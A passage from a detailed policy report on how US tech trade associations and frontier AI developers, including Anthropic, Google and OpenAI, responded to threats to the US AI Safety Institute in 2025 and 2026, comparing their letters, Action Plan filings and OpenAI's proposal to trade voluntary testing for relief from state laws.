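The letter did not mention the institute or use the words "safety", "testing" or "evaluation". Its closest reference to the institute's work was a passing mention of the Commerce Department's "protection of national security". It gave much more space to Trump's record, tracing NIST's work on AI to his first term and citing his 2019 executive order and the standards plan that followed. It also praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, released in 2023 when Biden was president.

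They then accepted much of the administration's case for change. "We recognize the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach," they wrote, but warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives will have ramifications" for American leadership in AI. They proposed "a reshaped approach" that would align NIST's expertise with security and economic goals, and did not ask Lutnick to rehire the 73 people.

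The phrase "these initiatives" could be read to include the institute, but Lutnick could have closed the institute and still kept every programme the letter mentions. Although the letter defended NIST politely but clearly, it defended the institute so indirectly that he could have missed it.

The press made the letter sound tougher than it was. FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* (2025) led with the warning about American leadership and described the signatories as "top tech trade associations", though several were not trade associations. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy are advocacy groups, and the Center for Data Innovation is part of a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

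Five of the eight signatories had also signed the October 2024 letter, so different signatories don't fully explain the change in language. SIIA is the clearest case. When it joined the 2024 letter, it called the creation of the institute "vital" for American innovation, competitiveness and national security. Five months later, it was listed first among the signatories of a letter that instead described NIST as having a "vital role".

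ITI, which had co-led the October letter, did not sign in March. It did sign a separate letter urging Lutnick to keep funding NIST's cybersecurity work, so it was not avoiding him or the subject of cuts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised that letter and noted that the cuts under consideration could affect staff working on AI safety. ITI may have disliked the AI letter's wording, its members may have disagreed about it, or it may have preferred to deal with Lutnick on its own. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Consumer Technology Association also signed in October but not in March.

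### Which companies stood behind the associations

Most frontier developers had some connection to the March letter through groups they belonged to or funded. Google's was the most extensive. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its 2025 list of the politically active groups that receive its largest contributions, includes five of the eight signatories and the parent of a sixth. Meta lists CCIA and TechNet as memberships, and SIIA, Engine and ITIF separately as outside groups it worked with. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists payments of at least $10,000 each to CCIA and Engine.

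| Signatory in March 2025 | Frontier developers with a documented tie |
|---|---|
| TechNet | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| Engine | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| SIIA | Google, Meta |
| ITIF (parent of the Center for Data Innovation) | Google, Meta |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Google |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy | None known |

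The table probably understates Amazon's ties, since Amazon also gave $5,000 to TechNet's Illinois arm in 2025. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries depend on two undated TechNet announcements, one welcoming each company. Both had probably joined by March 2025, but the announcements do not prove it.

Microsoft has no known tie to any of the eight signatories. Its published list of trade-association memberships for the 2024 fiscal year shows a six-figure payment to ITI and nothing to TechNet, SIIA or CCIA. The list covers only memberships costing $25,000 or more, and the fiscal year ended before the letter, so smaller or newer memberships could be missing. On this evidence, ITI was the group most likely to represent Microsoft in a joint letter, and it did not sign. Microsoft nevertheless later endorsed the institute's work more plainly than OpenAI, which probably belonged to TechNet, so ties to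 the signatories are a poor guide to how strongly a company supported the institute.

The companies warn against treating an association's position as their own. Google says in *Transparency* that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its "entire agenda". This is plausible, since its list includes both the American Civil Liberties Union and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Meta disclaims endorsement of "any particular organization or policy", and Microsoft says it is unrealistic to expect any group's agenda to match its own in every area.

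These disclaimers are convenient, but the companies expect something for their money. In its statement, Amazon describes many of the groups it pays as engaging in "indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company". Microsoft reviews its memberships every year and will not support groups that put most of their effort into opposing its direct business interests. An association that relies on such members is unlikely to sign a letter that several of the largest strongly oppose.

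The March letter therefore suggests that Google and Meta, at least, could accept a mild defence of NIST. It does not show that either company asked for the letter or saw it in advance, much less that they wanted to keep the institute. An association also needs wording that all its members can accept, and most members of TechNet or SIIA have never had a model to submit for testing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety, could have spoken for the developers but signed neither letter. According to its *Membership*, its members are exactly the six developers that signed in October. Since the Forum also did not sign in 2024, when all six openly supported the institute, its absence in 2025 probably does not indicate a change.

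### The February 2026 letter

Trade associations wrote to Lutnick about NIST's AI work again on 12 February 2026, this time much more directly. Ten of them asked him to preserve the AI Risk Management Framework, according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026). ITI and BSA signed again, along with the Consumer Technology Association. SIIA and TechNet also signed, and are the only two organisations on all three letters. The other signatories included associations of banks, carmakers, and cable and wireless companies.

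The administration's AI Action Plan had called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Lobbyists told Axios they feared a broader rewrite, which could disrupt companies' existing compliance work and prompt states to write their own versions. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* also quotes the associations' argument that the framework was "the ideal vehicle" for the administration's priorities.

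The tone was as deferential as in March 2025. The associations accepted that the Commerce Department would make "targeted modifications" to match the administration's agenda. But they asked Lutnick to "preserve the framework's core structure and functions" and said companies had "invested heavily in implementing it". Nobody had written to him about the institute in such terms in the March letter.

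The omission of the institute from the 2026 letter means little, since the institute had survived by then and the Action Plan supported its work. The comparison is more useful for showing that an industry group speaks plainly when its members have money at stake. Banks and carmakers have built internal procedures around the framework and would have to pay to rebuild them, but few would notice if the government stopped testing frontier models.

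### Tactics or weaker commitment

One explanation for the institute's absence from the March 2025 letter is that the letter was worded for a hostile audience. The best evidence for this is that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy signed it, though both had publicly defended the institute by name in February. Their support for a letter that left the institute out was therefore compatible with caring about it a great deal.

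A general plea for NIST was also a sensible tactic, because it could protect the institute without forcing Lutnick to defend a Biden programme with "safety" in its name. NIST's work on AI standards had roots in Trump's first term, so Lutnick could support it more easily. By 10 March the institute had probably escaped the first round of dismissals, and drawing attention to it might have done more harm than good.

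The other explanation is that the industry cared less about the institute than about the rest of NIST. The associations named the Risk Management Framework in both 2025 and 2026 but stopped mentioning the institute in their letters as soon as it was in danger. However, the framework was also politically safer to support, which weakens this evidence. Congress had provided the basis for it in a bill passed during Trump's first term, and the Action Plan proposed revising it rather than abolishing it.

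The associations did confront the administration in a later dispute, which is better evidence that the institute was a low priority. In 2026, CCIA, ITI and TechNet joined a court brief supporting Anthropic after the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* quotes their complaint that letting agencies bypass the law on presidential orders "is not the system Congress designed". They were blunt when a member's business was under attack, but responded far more gently to the threat to the institute, which did not put any company's revenue at risk.

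Some of the companies and associations were also willing to work with the institute's opponents on other matters. Meta, Microsoft, ITI, SIIA and TechNet are all on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. Their support suggests that Cruz's hostility to the institute did not seriously deter them from working with him, though it does not show that they shared his low opinion of it.

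Given who signed the March letter, tactics probably explain most of its wording. They explain the missing companies less well, because a developer that wanted to be tactful could have signed such a mild letter, which praised the president in its first paragraph. The organisers may have wanted only associations and advocacy groups, or had too little time to get approval from corporate lawyers. If they did invite the six companies from October, the refusals would be the clearest sign that support for the institute had depended on its being uncontroversial.

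## What Anthropic, Google and others asked the White House to keep

On 6 March 2025, three days after the dismissals at NIST, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to "Preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce". No other frontier developer is known to have asked for this so directly while the institute's future was in doubt. OpenAI mentioned the institute a week after Anthropic did, but proposed reinventing it. Google wanted NIST to continue most of the institute's work but did not mention the institute. Meta and Amazon seem to have written mainly about other things.

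Anthropic, Google and the others answered the same public request for comments on the AI Action Plan within a few days of each other, so what they asked for can be compared.

### The request for comments

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened the request on 6 February, the day after Kelly left the institute. The office asked which policies should have priority in the plan, which Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. Anyone could reply until 15 March. The official docket, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. The government released them on 24 April, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, but many respondents had already published their own (Tech Brew, 2025).

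The reports of planned mass dismissals at NIST and the much smaller round of dismissals on 3 March both came during the comment period. The companies filed near the end of that period, when the institute had probably avoided mass dismissals, but they may not have known that. A few days after the deadline, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* still described the institute as "currently being gutted", and Lutnick had not announced what he would do with it.

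A filing was a slow way to save the institute. The White House had until mid-July to finish the plan, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), while DOGE could have staff dismissed within days. NIST also belongs to the Commerce Department, not the science office, so a company that wanted to stop the layoffs would have called Lutnick. The filings are therefore better evidence of what each company wanted from the government in the long run than of how it reacted to the layoffs.

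A company could also ask for a dozen things in one document without ranking them or giving anything up, and it knew what the administration wanted to hear. In its request for comments, the administration had warned against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on private companies. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) quotes Vance's call in Paris to "catch lightning in a bottle" on its first page. Anthropic promised American "dominance". Since the companies were all flattering the same reader, the differences between their requests are more informative than the tone they share.

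### Anthropic's request

Anthropic put testing first, ahead of export controls, security at AI companies and energy. It wanted the government to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for military and intelligence uses as well as dangers.

It made four recommendations on testing:

- The administration should keep the institute and build on the testing agreements it had signed with American companies, including Anthropic.
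- NIST should develop a full set of national security evaluations with the developers, consulting the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and a protocol for running them systematically.
- The government should have the classified computing facilities that thorough tests require.
- It should build a team with expertise in both national security and AI, to look for vulnerabilities and assess systems already in use.

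The administration could have closed the institute and still done most of this by giving the evaluations to another part of NIST and hiring the experts elsewhere. Anthropic named the institute in its request, although a general request for testing would have been safer.

The request for a team of experts is a little odd, because the institute already was such a team, or the beginnings of one, and the administration had just considered dismissing nearly all of it. Anthropic did not mention this or ask for more money for the institute, though it did ask for more for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Anthropic's request for classified computing went further than the mandate Lutnick announced in June, which covered only unclassified evaluations.

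Anthropic's reason for wanting this capacity went further than the recommendations. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. But the government could not yet decide whether to do so, because it lacked the means to produce and weigh the evidence. On this view, the government should first learn to test models, then use voluntary tests to find out how dangerous they are, and only then decide whether to require testing.

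The argument could appeal to people who disagree about regulation. Opponents of new rules can support the capacity to test because the results might show that rules are unnecessary, and supporters can back it because Congress would otherwise be guessing. But a government able to test models is closer to requiring tests, so opponents might prefer that it never gain that ability. Anthropic did not hide this possibility, and cited its own earlier case for regulation in a footnote. Volunteering this was brave, because the administration had repealed Biden's requirement to share safety data six weeks earlier.

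One of Anthropic's two pieces of evidence was its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. The model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

This is a modest but concrete example of the institute's usefulness. Anthropic said the exercises validated what it had already found, and did not identify anything the institute had caught that its own testers had missed. Without the institute, the government would have had only Anthropic's word for these findings, even if the company would have known about them anyway. A company with a less worrying result to report would have had good reason to want an outside check.

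The other evidence concerned R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic conceded that R1 was not capable enough to be a national security problem, but presented it as a warning about later models.

The need for a government testing body is clearer with R1 than with Claude. American developers can test their own models and sign agreements with the government, but a foreign company can release a model online without doing either. The US government then has to find out quickly what the model can do. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they are better evidence that an institute is needed than that the existing one has done its job well.

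Anthropic made its case almost entirely in terms of national security. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, noted that the company's filing used the word "safety" only in connection with the institute, and compared the approach to "hiding a pill inside a spoonful of peanut butter". The comparison is fair to the tone but makes the filing sound more devious than it was. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were already among the main concerns of the institute's staff, so describing their work as national security testing was accurate.

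Anthropic said almost nothing about the danger that people might lose control of an advanced system. Its closest proposal was that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study how to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It did not suggest that the institute do this.

Anthropic asked publicly for the institute to be preserved, but it does not seem to have wanted to draw attention to the request. Its announcement of the filing listed national security testing first among six subjects but did not name the institute. The request appeared only in the full document.

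### Google's case for testing at home

Google filed a week after Anthropic. It discussed government testing on page 10 of 12, in a section about promoting American AI abroad. It urged the Commerce Department, and especially NIST, to "continue" its part in setting standards and its "critical frontier security work". Google also called it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models itself in areas where it had unique expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

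| Task Google proposed for Commerce and NIST | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks | Tests that a company can choose to take |
| Guidelines for responsible scaling and security | Advice on strengthening safeguards as models become more capable |
| Research on safety benchmarks and mitigations | Better measures of risk, and protections such as "tamper-proofing" that users cannot easily remove |
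| Help in building a private evaluation sector | Outside firms and organisations that can test models too |

The four tasks Google listed are close to a description of the institute's work. "Continue" also implies that someone at the Commerce Department was already doing them, and at NIST that was mainly the institute. An official who knew the agency would have understood that Google meant the institute, but one who wanted to close it could have moved the tasks to another office and truthfully told Google that its request had been met.

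Google had named the institute five months earlier, in the letter asking Congress to make it permanent. It may have left the name out of its White House submission because it had less of a relationship to protect than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements in August 2024. NIST did not announce one with Google DeepMind until May 2026. Google may also have had its audience in mind. Its submission complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and asking to keep a Biden-era safety body would have been hard to reconcile with that complaint.

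Google did not ask for staff or money for NIST either, although NIST had just been threatened with mass dismissals. It did ask for adequate resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security and "continued staffing" for the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which reviews patents that may have been granted in error.

The most original part of Google's proposal was a system of "home government" testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". A company would work with its own government on a small set of rigorous national security tests, and other governments would agree to accept the results. Otherwise, if 20 countries each insisted on their own tests before a release, Google would have to give 20 governments access to an unreleased model, answer their questions and wait for their results.

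Google would save time and money, and fewer foreign officials would handle a valuable product before its release. It would also be protected from compulsory testing abroad, because taking part in the voluntary American evaluations would satisfy governments that might otherwise impose their own. Google proposed a fairly modest requirement for taking part, which was that a company "demonstrate collaboration" with its home government. It did not say what would happen if the tests went badly.

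Other countries have less to gain from this. A government worried about discrimination or privacy would learn nothing about either from an American test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would also have to trust American officials to be candid about the faults of American companies while those officials were promising to support the companies against foreign rivals. Google proposed keeping the tests narrow and scientific and making the arrangement reciprocal. That might persuade close allies such as Britain, whose institute already worked with the American one, but the European Union seems to have less reason to give up its own rules in exchange.

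The scheme gave Google a solid commercial reason to want a competent American testing body, because without one it would have no test from its home government to show anyone else. Google had less reason to care which office did the testing. It also asked for more partnerships with the Energy Department's national laboratories on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so it may have had an alternative in mind.

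Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models but, unlike OpenAI, did not offer testing in return. Its announcement of the filing mentioned preemption and the Commerce Department's role in international standards, but not NIST or the institute.

### The Frontier Model Forum's joint filing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit to which six of the seven companies belong, sent its own response the day after Google filed. *FMF Response* (2025) called the science of AI security and safety "still nascent" and asked the government to keep investing in ways of measuring AI systems, processes for managing their risks, and people with the relevant expertise. It described NIST as well placed to work on the measurement methods and risk management processes.

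The Forum also supported "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts", which the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for. It argued that the government has intelligence and expertise on weapons that no company can obtain for itself. A developer can ask its model hundreds of questions about pathogens, but may not know which of the answers would help someone build a weapon.

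Yet the Forum did not mention the American institute. The omission is strange because the Forum named the British institute and urged the government to strengthen coordination with "foreign AISIs", a job for which the American one was the obvious choice. The drafters can hardly have forgotten it, and they were not avoiding the word "safety", which they used several times.

The members may have expected the administration to rename or reorganise the institute and written something that would still make sense afterwards. They may also have disagreed with one another. Anthropic had asked the White House to keep the institute eight days earlier, so the omission does not show that every member wanted to avoid the subject.

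The filing is better evidence of Meta's and Amazon's views than the March letter to Lutnick, because a group of six frontier developers writing about its sole purpose cannot easily take a position that one of them dislikes. Both companies could probably accept voluntary government testing and a strong role for NIST in it. The filing is also the best evidence that support for government testing went beyond the companies with testing agreements.

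### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Axios, which saw a summary of Microsoft's filing before the deadline, reported that most of it concerned infrastructure, training, data, fraud and cybersecurity, but that it also included "support for NIST" and for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing resources. Brad Smith later told the Senate that Microsoft had asked the administration in this filing to invest in NIST. Microsoft therefore went further than Google or Anthropic in supporting the agency's budget, but no published account says that it mentioned the institute.

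Unlike its peers, Meta had not publicised its proposals by 17 March, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). It did give its submission to Platformer, which reported that most of it defended open-source models (those that other developers can download and adapt). Meta warned that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies set the global standard. It also wanted an executive order declaring that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use.

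Meta very probably ignored the AI Safety Institute in its submission. Platformer reported that the word "safety" did not appear there at all, which would mean Meta never used the institute's full name. Platformer's counts are not fully reliable, since it found the word only once in OpenAI's submission, where it occurs at least three times. But PYMNTS does not mention the institute in its summary of Meta's requests either.

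Meta may have had a reason to be unenthusiastic about government testing. Its business depended on giving away its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government test that found a danger in an open model would be an argument against releasing it. Anthropic had also just asked the administration to test models "released onto the open internet" and to restrict exports of some model weights. Still, Meta was hardly an opponent of the institute, since it had signed the October 2024 letter supporting it.

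Amazon's position is the least certain among the companies that filed. PYMNTS's summary of its filing lists requests on energy, education, federal agencies' use of AI, and international standards to make countries' rules compatible, but mentions neither NIST nor the institute. However, PYMNTS also left NIST out of its summary of Microsoft's filing, which certainly mentioned it, so Amazon's filing could have discussed NIST too.

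No filing by xAI has been found. The company does not seem to have published one, and Axios, Meyer and PYMNTS do not mention it in their accounts of the submissions, though reporters could have overlooked a filing among 10,000 responses. xAI also had less need to comment publicly than other companies because its owner was working inside the government.

### Which companies named the institute

The table includes OpenAI, whose head of global affairs proposed "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the government (Lehane, 2025).

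| | Filed | Named the institute? | Position on its future | Related requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | Yes | Preserve it | National security evaluations, classified computing, an expert team |
| OpenAI | 13 March | Yes | Perhaps "reimagine" it | Voluntary testing, with the Commerce Department in charge |
| Google | 13 March | No | None stated | Four testing and safety tasks for Commerce and NIST; foreign recognition of American tests |
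| Microsoft | By 15 March | Not according to published summaries | None known | Support for NIST and investment in it |
| Meta | By 15 March | Very probably not | None known | Freedom to release open models |
| Amazon | By 15 March | Not according to the published summary | None known | Compatible international standards |
| xAI | No filing found | | | |
| Frontier Model Forum | 14 March | No | None stated | Voluntary government evaluations; a strong role for NIST |

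No company is known to have asked the administration to close the institute or end its model testing, even though the administration was hostile to Biden's AI policies and had asked which burdens to remove. Google and others used the occasion to complain about export rules and state laws. A frontier developer that considered the institute a nuisance could also have said so and expected a sympathetic hearing.

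The only two companies known to have named the institute were the two that had testing agreements with it. They knew its staff and had something to lose if it disappeared. To the other companies it was a promising idea, which they had supported when both parties in Congress did. These ties seem to explain the difference better than general concern about safety does, because OpenAI proposed a use for the institute even though the rest of its filing was at least as eager as Google's to please the administration.

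Fear of the word "safety" probably had some effect, but naming the institute was less risky than the other companies may have thought. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked the government in its own filing to "preserve, but refocus" the institute, in TechTarget's words. The think tank was one of the eight organisations that had written to Lutnick on 10 March without mentioning the institute, but it was evidently prepared to defend the institute by name when it did not have to agree the text with the other seven.

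Its wording also shows that a company could comfortably take a middle position, agreeing with the administration that the institute had the wrong priorities while still asking the administration to keep the office. OpenAI took roughly this position, and Lutnick did something similar in June. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have done the same with little risk.

The press paid more attention to copyright. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, described how newspapers and Hollywood opposed requests by Google and OpenAI to train their models on copyrighted work. More than 400 film and television stars signed a submission against the requests. Companies were clearly willing to make unpopular requests in this docket when enough money was involved, so reluctance to attract criticism cannot be the whole reason most of them left the institute out of their submissions.

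In the spring, the government made a second request for comments, this time on its plan for AI research. The request ran from 29 April to 29 May, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, so it closed five days before Lutnick renamed the institute. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reports that Google, Anthropic, Amazon and IBM wanted diverse research investments, federal leadership on standards, and partnerships between government and industry. For Google and Amazon, this matches what they had wanted in March. Because the request was about research spending, the responses are weak evidence of the companies' views on the institute.

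The Action Plan, published in July, supported the renamed center's evaluations. In a statement that the White House quoted, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own filing. The plan's recommendations on testing do resemble Anthropic's, but Google, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum had also asked for government evaluations of national security risks, and Lutnick had decided to keep the office more than a month before the plan came out.

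## OpenAI's proposal to exchange testing for relief from state laws

On 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state AI laws if they volunteered their models for federal testing. It suggested that the institute, in some new form, might run the scheme. OpenAI changed the terms several times over the next 18 months. By June 2026, it wanted Congress to make the testing compulsory and still wanted it to override state AI laws.

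### The terms of the exchange

Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, put the proposal first in the company's filing on the AI Action Plan, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He described a tradition in which companies give the government "learnings and access" and receive relief in return.

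The exchange would have worked roughly like this:

1. A company would choose to work with the Commerce Department, which would run the scheme together with the White House's AI czar. Taking part would be "purely voluntary and optional".
2. The company would keep the government informed about the risks of its models and about capabilities useful to the country. Some of the testing would take place on secure federal premises.
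3. The government would give the company tools and classified threat intelligence, for example on economic espionage by China.
4. The government would also make it easier for the company to win federal contracts, including national security work, and would protect any information the company had shared.
5. The company would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security".

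Lehane told Bloomberg, in an interview that Insurance Journal carried, that "part of the incentive" for companies ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He thought state reviews would be nowhere near as good as a federal one.

A company would have earned this relief by taking part in the testing. Lehane did not say what would happen if the tests showed that a model was dangerous, or whether the company would have to fix anything before receiving the relief. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the institute, so it would have gained a large reward for something it was doing anyway.

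The White House could not have delivered the main reward, relief from state laws, on its own. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption of state laws, existing or prospective, "will require an act of Congress". The administration could share intelligence and ease contracting without Congress, so testing could have started long before the companies got their relief. The companies also faced few state rules to be relieved of yet. Lehane's one example of a state rule on frontier model security was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous year.

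The institute had a small part in the proposal. Lehane suggested that the Commerce Department might provide a single "front door" to the government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". He was a little more definite with Bloomberg, saying the institute could be the main contact between government and industry. OpenAI's (2025) public summary of the filing described the voluntary partnership and the burden of state laws but did not name the institute. Lehane did not mention the threatened dismissals at NIST or ask for more staff.

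Even so, the proposal may have helped the institute. Officials who disliked a Biden-era safety office had little reason to keep it, but they might have kept one that could help American companies escape state regulation. Lehane said only that the institute would "perhaps" have this role, so officials could still have given the job to someone else.

OpenAI probably did not devise the exchange in response to the cuts. Lehane wrote that the filing's proposals, apart from those on copyright, came from the company's Economic Blueprint. OpenAI had released the blueprint in January, before anyone reported a plan to dismiss the institute's staff. In the filing, OpenAI gave the institute a place in a campaign against state laws that was already under way.

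### What Lutnick adopted

Lutnick's June 2025 mandate for the renamed center resembles OpenAI's proposal in several ways. Much of it also resembles a directive that President Biden had signed the previous October, Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison needs all three texts:

| | Biden, October 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
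|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | The institute, as "primary" contact for testing | A single "front door", perhaps a reimagined institute | The center, as "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risks to test for | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy; also privacy, bias and free expression | National security risks, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
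| Foreign models | Not among the institute's testing duties | Comparison with American models; checks for back doors and malign influence | Comparison with American models; checks for backdoors and malign foreign influence |
| Threat intelligence for companies | Promised, from federal agencies | Yes, including classified intelligence | Not mentioned |
| Easier contracting and protection of shared information | Not part of the institute's testing role | Yes | Not mentioned |
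| Preemption and liability protection | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI got an office much like the one it had described, but the statement offered companies hardly any of the rewards.

These matches do not prove that OpenAI's filing had any influence, and most of them predate it. The White House fact sheet on Biden's memorandum had already called the institute industry's "primary port of contact", which is very close to a front door. The fact sheet also said developers would receive timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The day after Lutnick's announcement, FedScoop wrote that the renamed body's primary role was "more or less the same".

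The wording suggests that Lutnick's staff worked from Biden's text. Biden and Lutnick both listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks, in that order, and both specified that the tests would be "unclassified". OpenAI had written "cyber, CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Lutnick's staff seem to have shortened Biden's list by removing system autonomy and the risks to civil rights, though OpenAI had not asked them to remove either.

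If OpenAI influenced the center's duties, it most likely did so on foreign models. Lehane had asked the government to check them "for the potential for back doors or malign influence", and the US Department of Commerce told the center to look for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors". But these are stock phrases in national security circles. The filing also included a probably boilerplate notice permitting the government to reuse its text without attribution, and OpenAI put almost the same notice on a later filing. The idea could also have come from elsewhere, since DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington in January and Anthropic had asked for tests of foreign systems a week before OpenAI did.

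OpenAI's proposals and the center's duties also overlap on foreign regulation. In the export section of his filing, Lehane wanted the US to use diplomacy to represent companies' interests in standards bodies and encourage "pro-growth" safety policies abroad. Lutnick gave the center a version of that task. However, OpenAI had not proposed that the institute do this, and Google had also wanted the Commerce Department to promote American interests in international standards.

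Similar wording can also come from a company copying the government. In October 2025, OpenAI urged that the center "guard against burdensome international regulations" in coordination with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Lutnick had used nearly the same words and named the same laboratory in June.

None of the people best placed to credit OpenAI did so. MacKenzie credited industry groups only in general. Lehane later described the office as created under Biden and strengthened under Trump, and claimed no part in either. This is only mild evidence against OpenAI having had much influence, because a company that had shaped a government decision in private might prefer not to boast about it. At most, OpenAI probably strengthened an existing case for keeping the office and added some support for testing foreign models.

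Lutnick's statement did not mention preemption, but this does not mean that the administration rejected it, because a Commerce Secretary cannot override state law. In December 2025, after some Republicans had failed to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against such laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Lawfare noted that the order "did not formally preempt state law". It relied on conditional funding and instructions to agencies. If it weakened state laws, every developer would benefit, including those that had never let the government test a model, whereas OpenAI had proposed that companies receive relief in exchange for testing.

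### The letter to California

OpenAI next sought relief directly from a state, which did not require Congress. On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on transparency and safety at frontier developers, Lehane wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to consider a developer compliant with its requirements if the developer had either entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the center, or signed a parallel framework like the European Union's code of practice for AI.

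OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had a testing agreement with the center and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code. The condition was also easier to meet than the one in March, at least on paper, because a company could satisfy California's requirements by signing the European code without giving the American center anything.

Lehane's main argument was that the center and the European framework had the capacity for reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. On this reasoning, a state serious about safety should steer developers towards the bodies best able to test them. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a warning about roughly 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, and said that start-ups could not absorb compliance costs the way large companies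 could.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, seven weeks after the letter. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) says the law imposes new safety and disclosure requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Within a month, OpenAI again asked the federal government to preempt state laws, so California evidently had not given the company the general exemption it wanted.

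OpenAI later came to support SB 53, and by September 2026 Lehane was writing that the company "has supported" it. That description omits OpenAI's initial request to let companies comply with the law by other means.

### Money, staff and secrecy

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI sent the White House science office another filing, mostly about electricity. Near the end, Lehane (2025) returned to the exchange, proposing that Congress offer companies "liability protections such as preemption" if they became partners of the center. In March he had asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security. He now extended the request to rules on "security and safety", which would more clearly cover the law Newsom had just signed.

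This time Lehane asked the government to equip the center fully with personnel and technical capabilities, including experts on frontier models, so that it could become a "lasting federal center of excellence". He also wanted the center to report every year on its evaluations and its partnerships with industry, and to publish advisories on foreign AI systems for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure.

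Lehane still wanted the center to become a "front door" four months after Lutnick had made it industry's primary point of contact. He seems to have thought that the title alone was not enough. He also wanted the center to bring together intelligence and coordinate other agencies, which would require many more people.

In the filing, Lehane also proposed that sensitive technical data companies voluntarily gave the center be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. There is a good case for this, since a detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous, and companies that feared disclosure might share less. But the public would then depend on the center's own reports to learn what it had found. The annual report Lehane proposed would have covered the center's activities, but not necessarily the results for each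 model.

### The 2026 blueprint

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers "to throw more money and support behind" the center by the time Congress began questioning it in August. ABC News carried the report as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which does not identify the document containing the request. The AP was most likely referring to the blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June, and perhaps also to Sam Altman's lobbying in Washington that week.

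OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the company's most detailed plan for the center. OpenAI wanted Congress to make the center permanent, fund it properly and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. The center would have access to classified computing and to experts from the national security agencies, and it would be able to hire as quickly and pay as competitively as CHIPS for America, the semiconductor programme.

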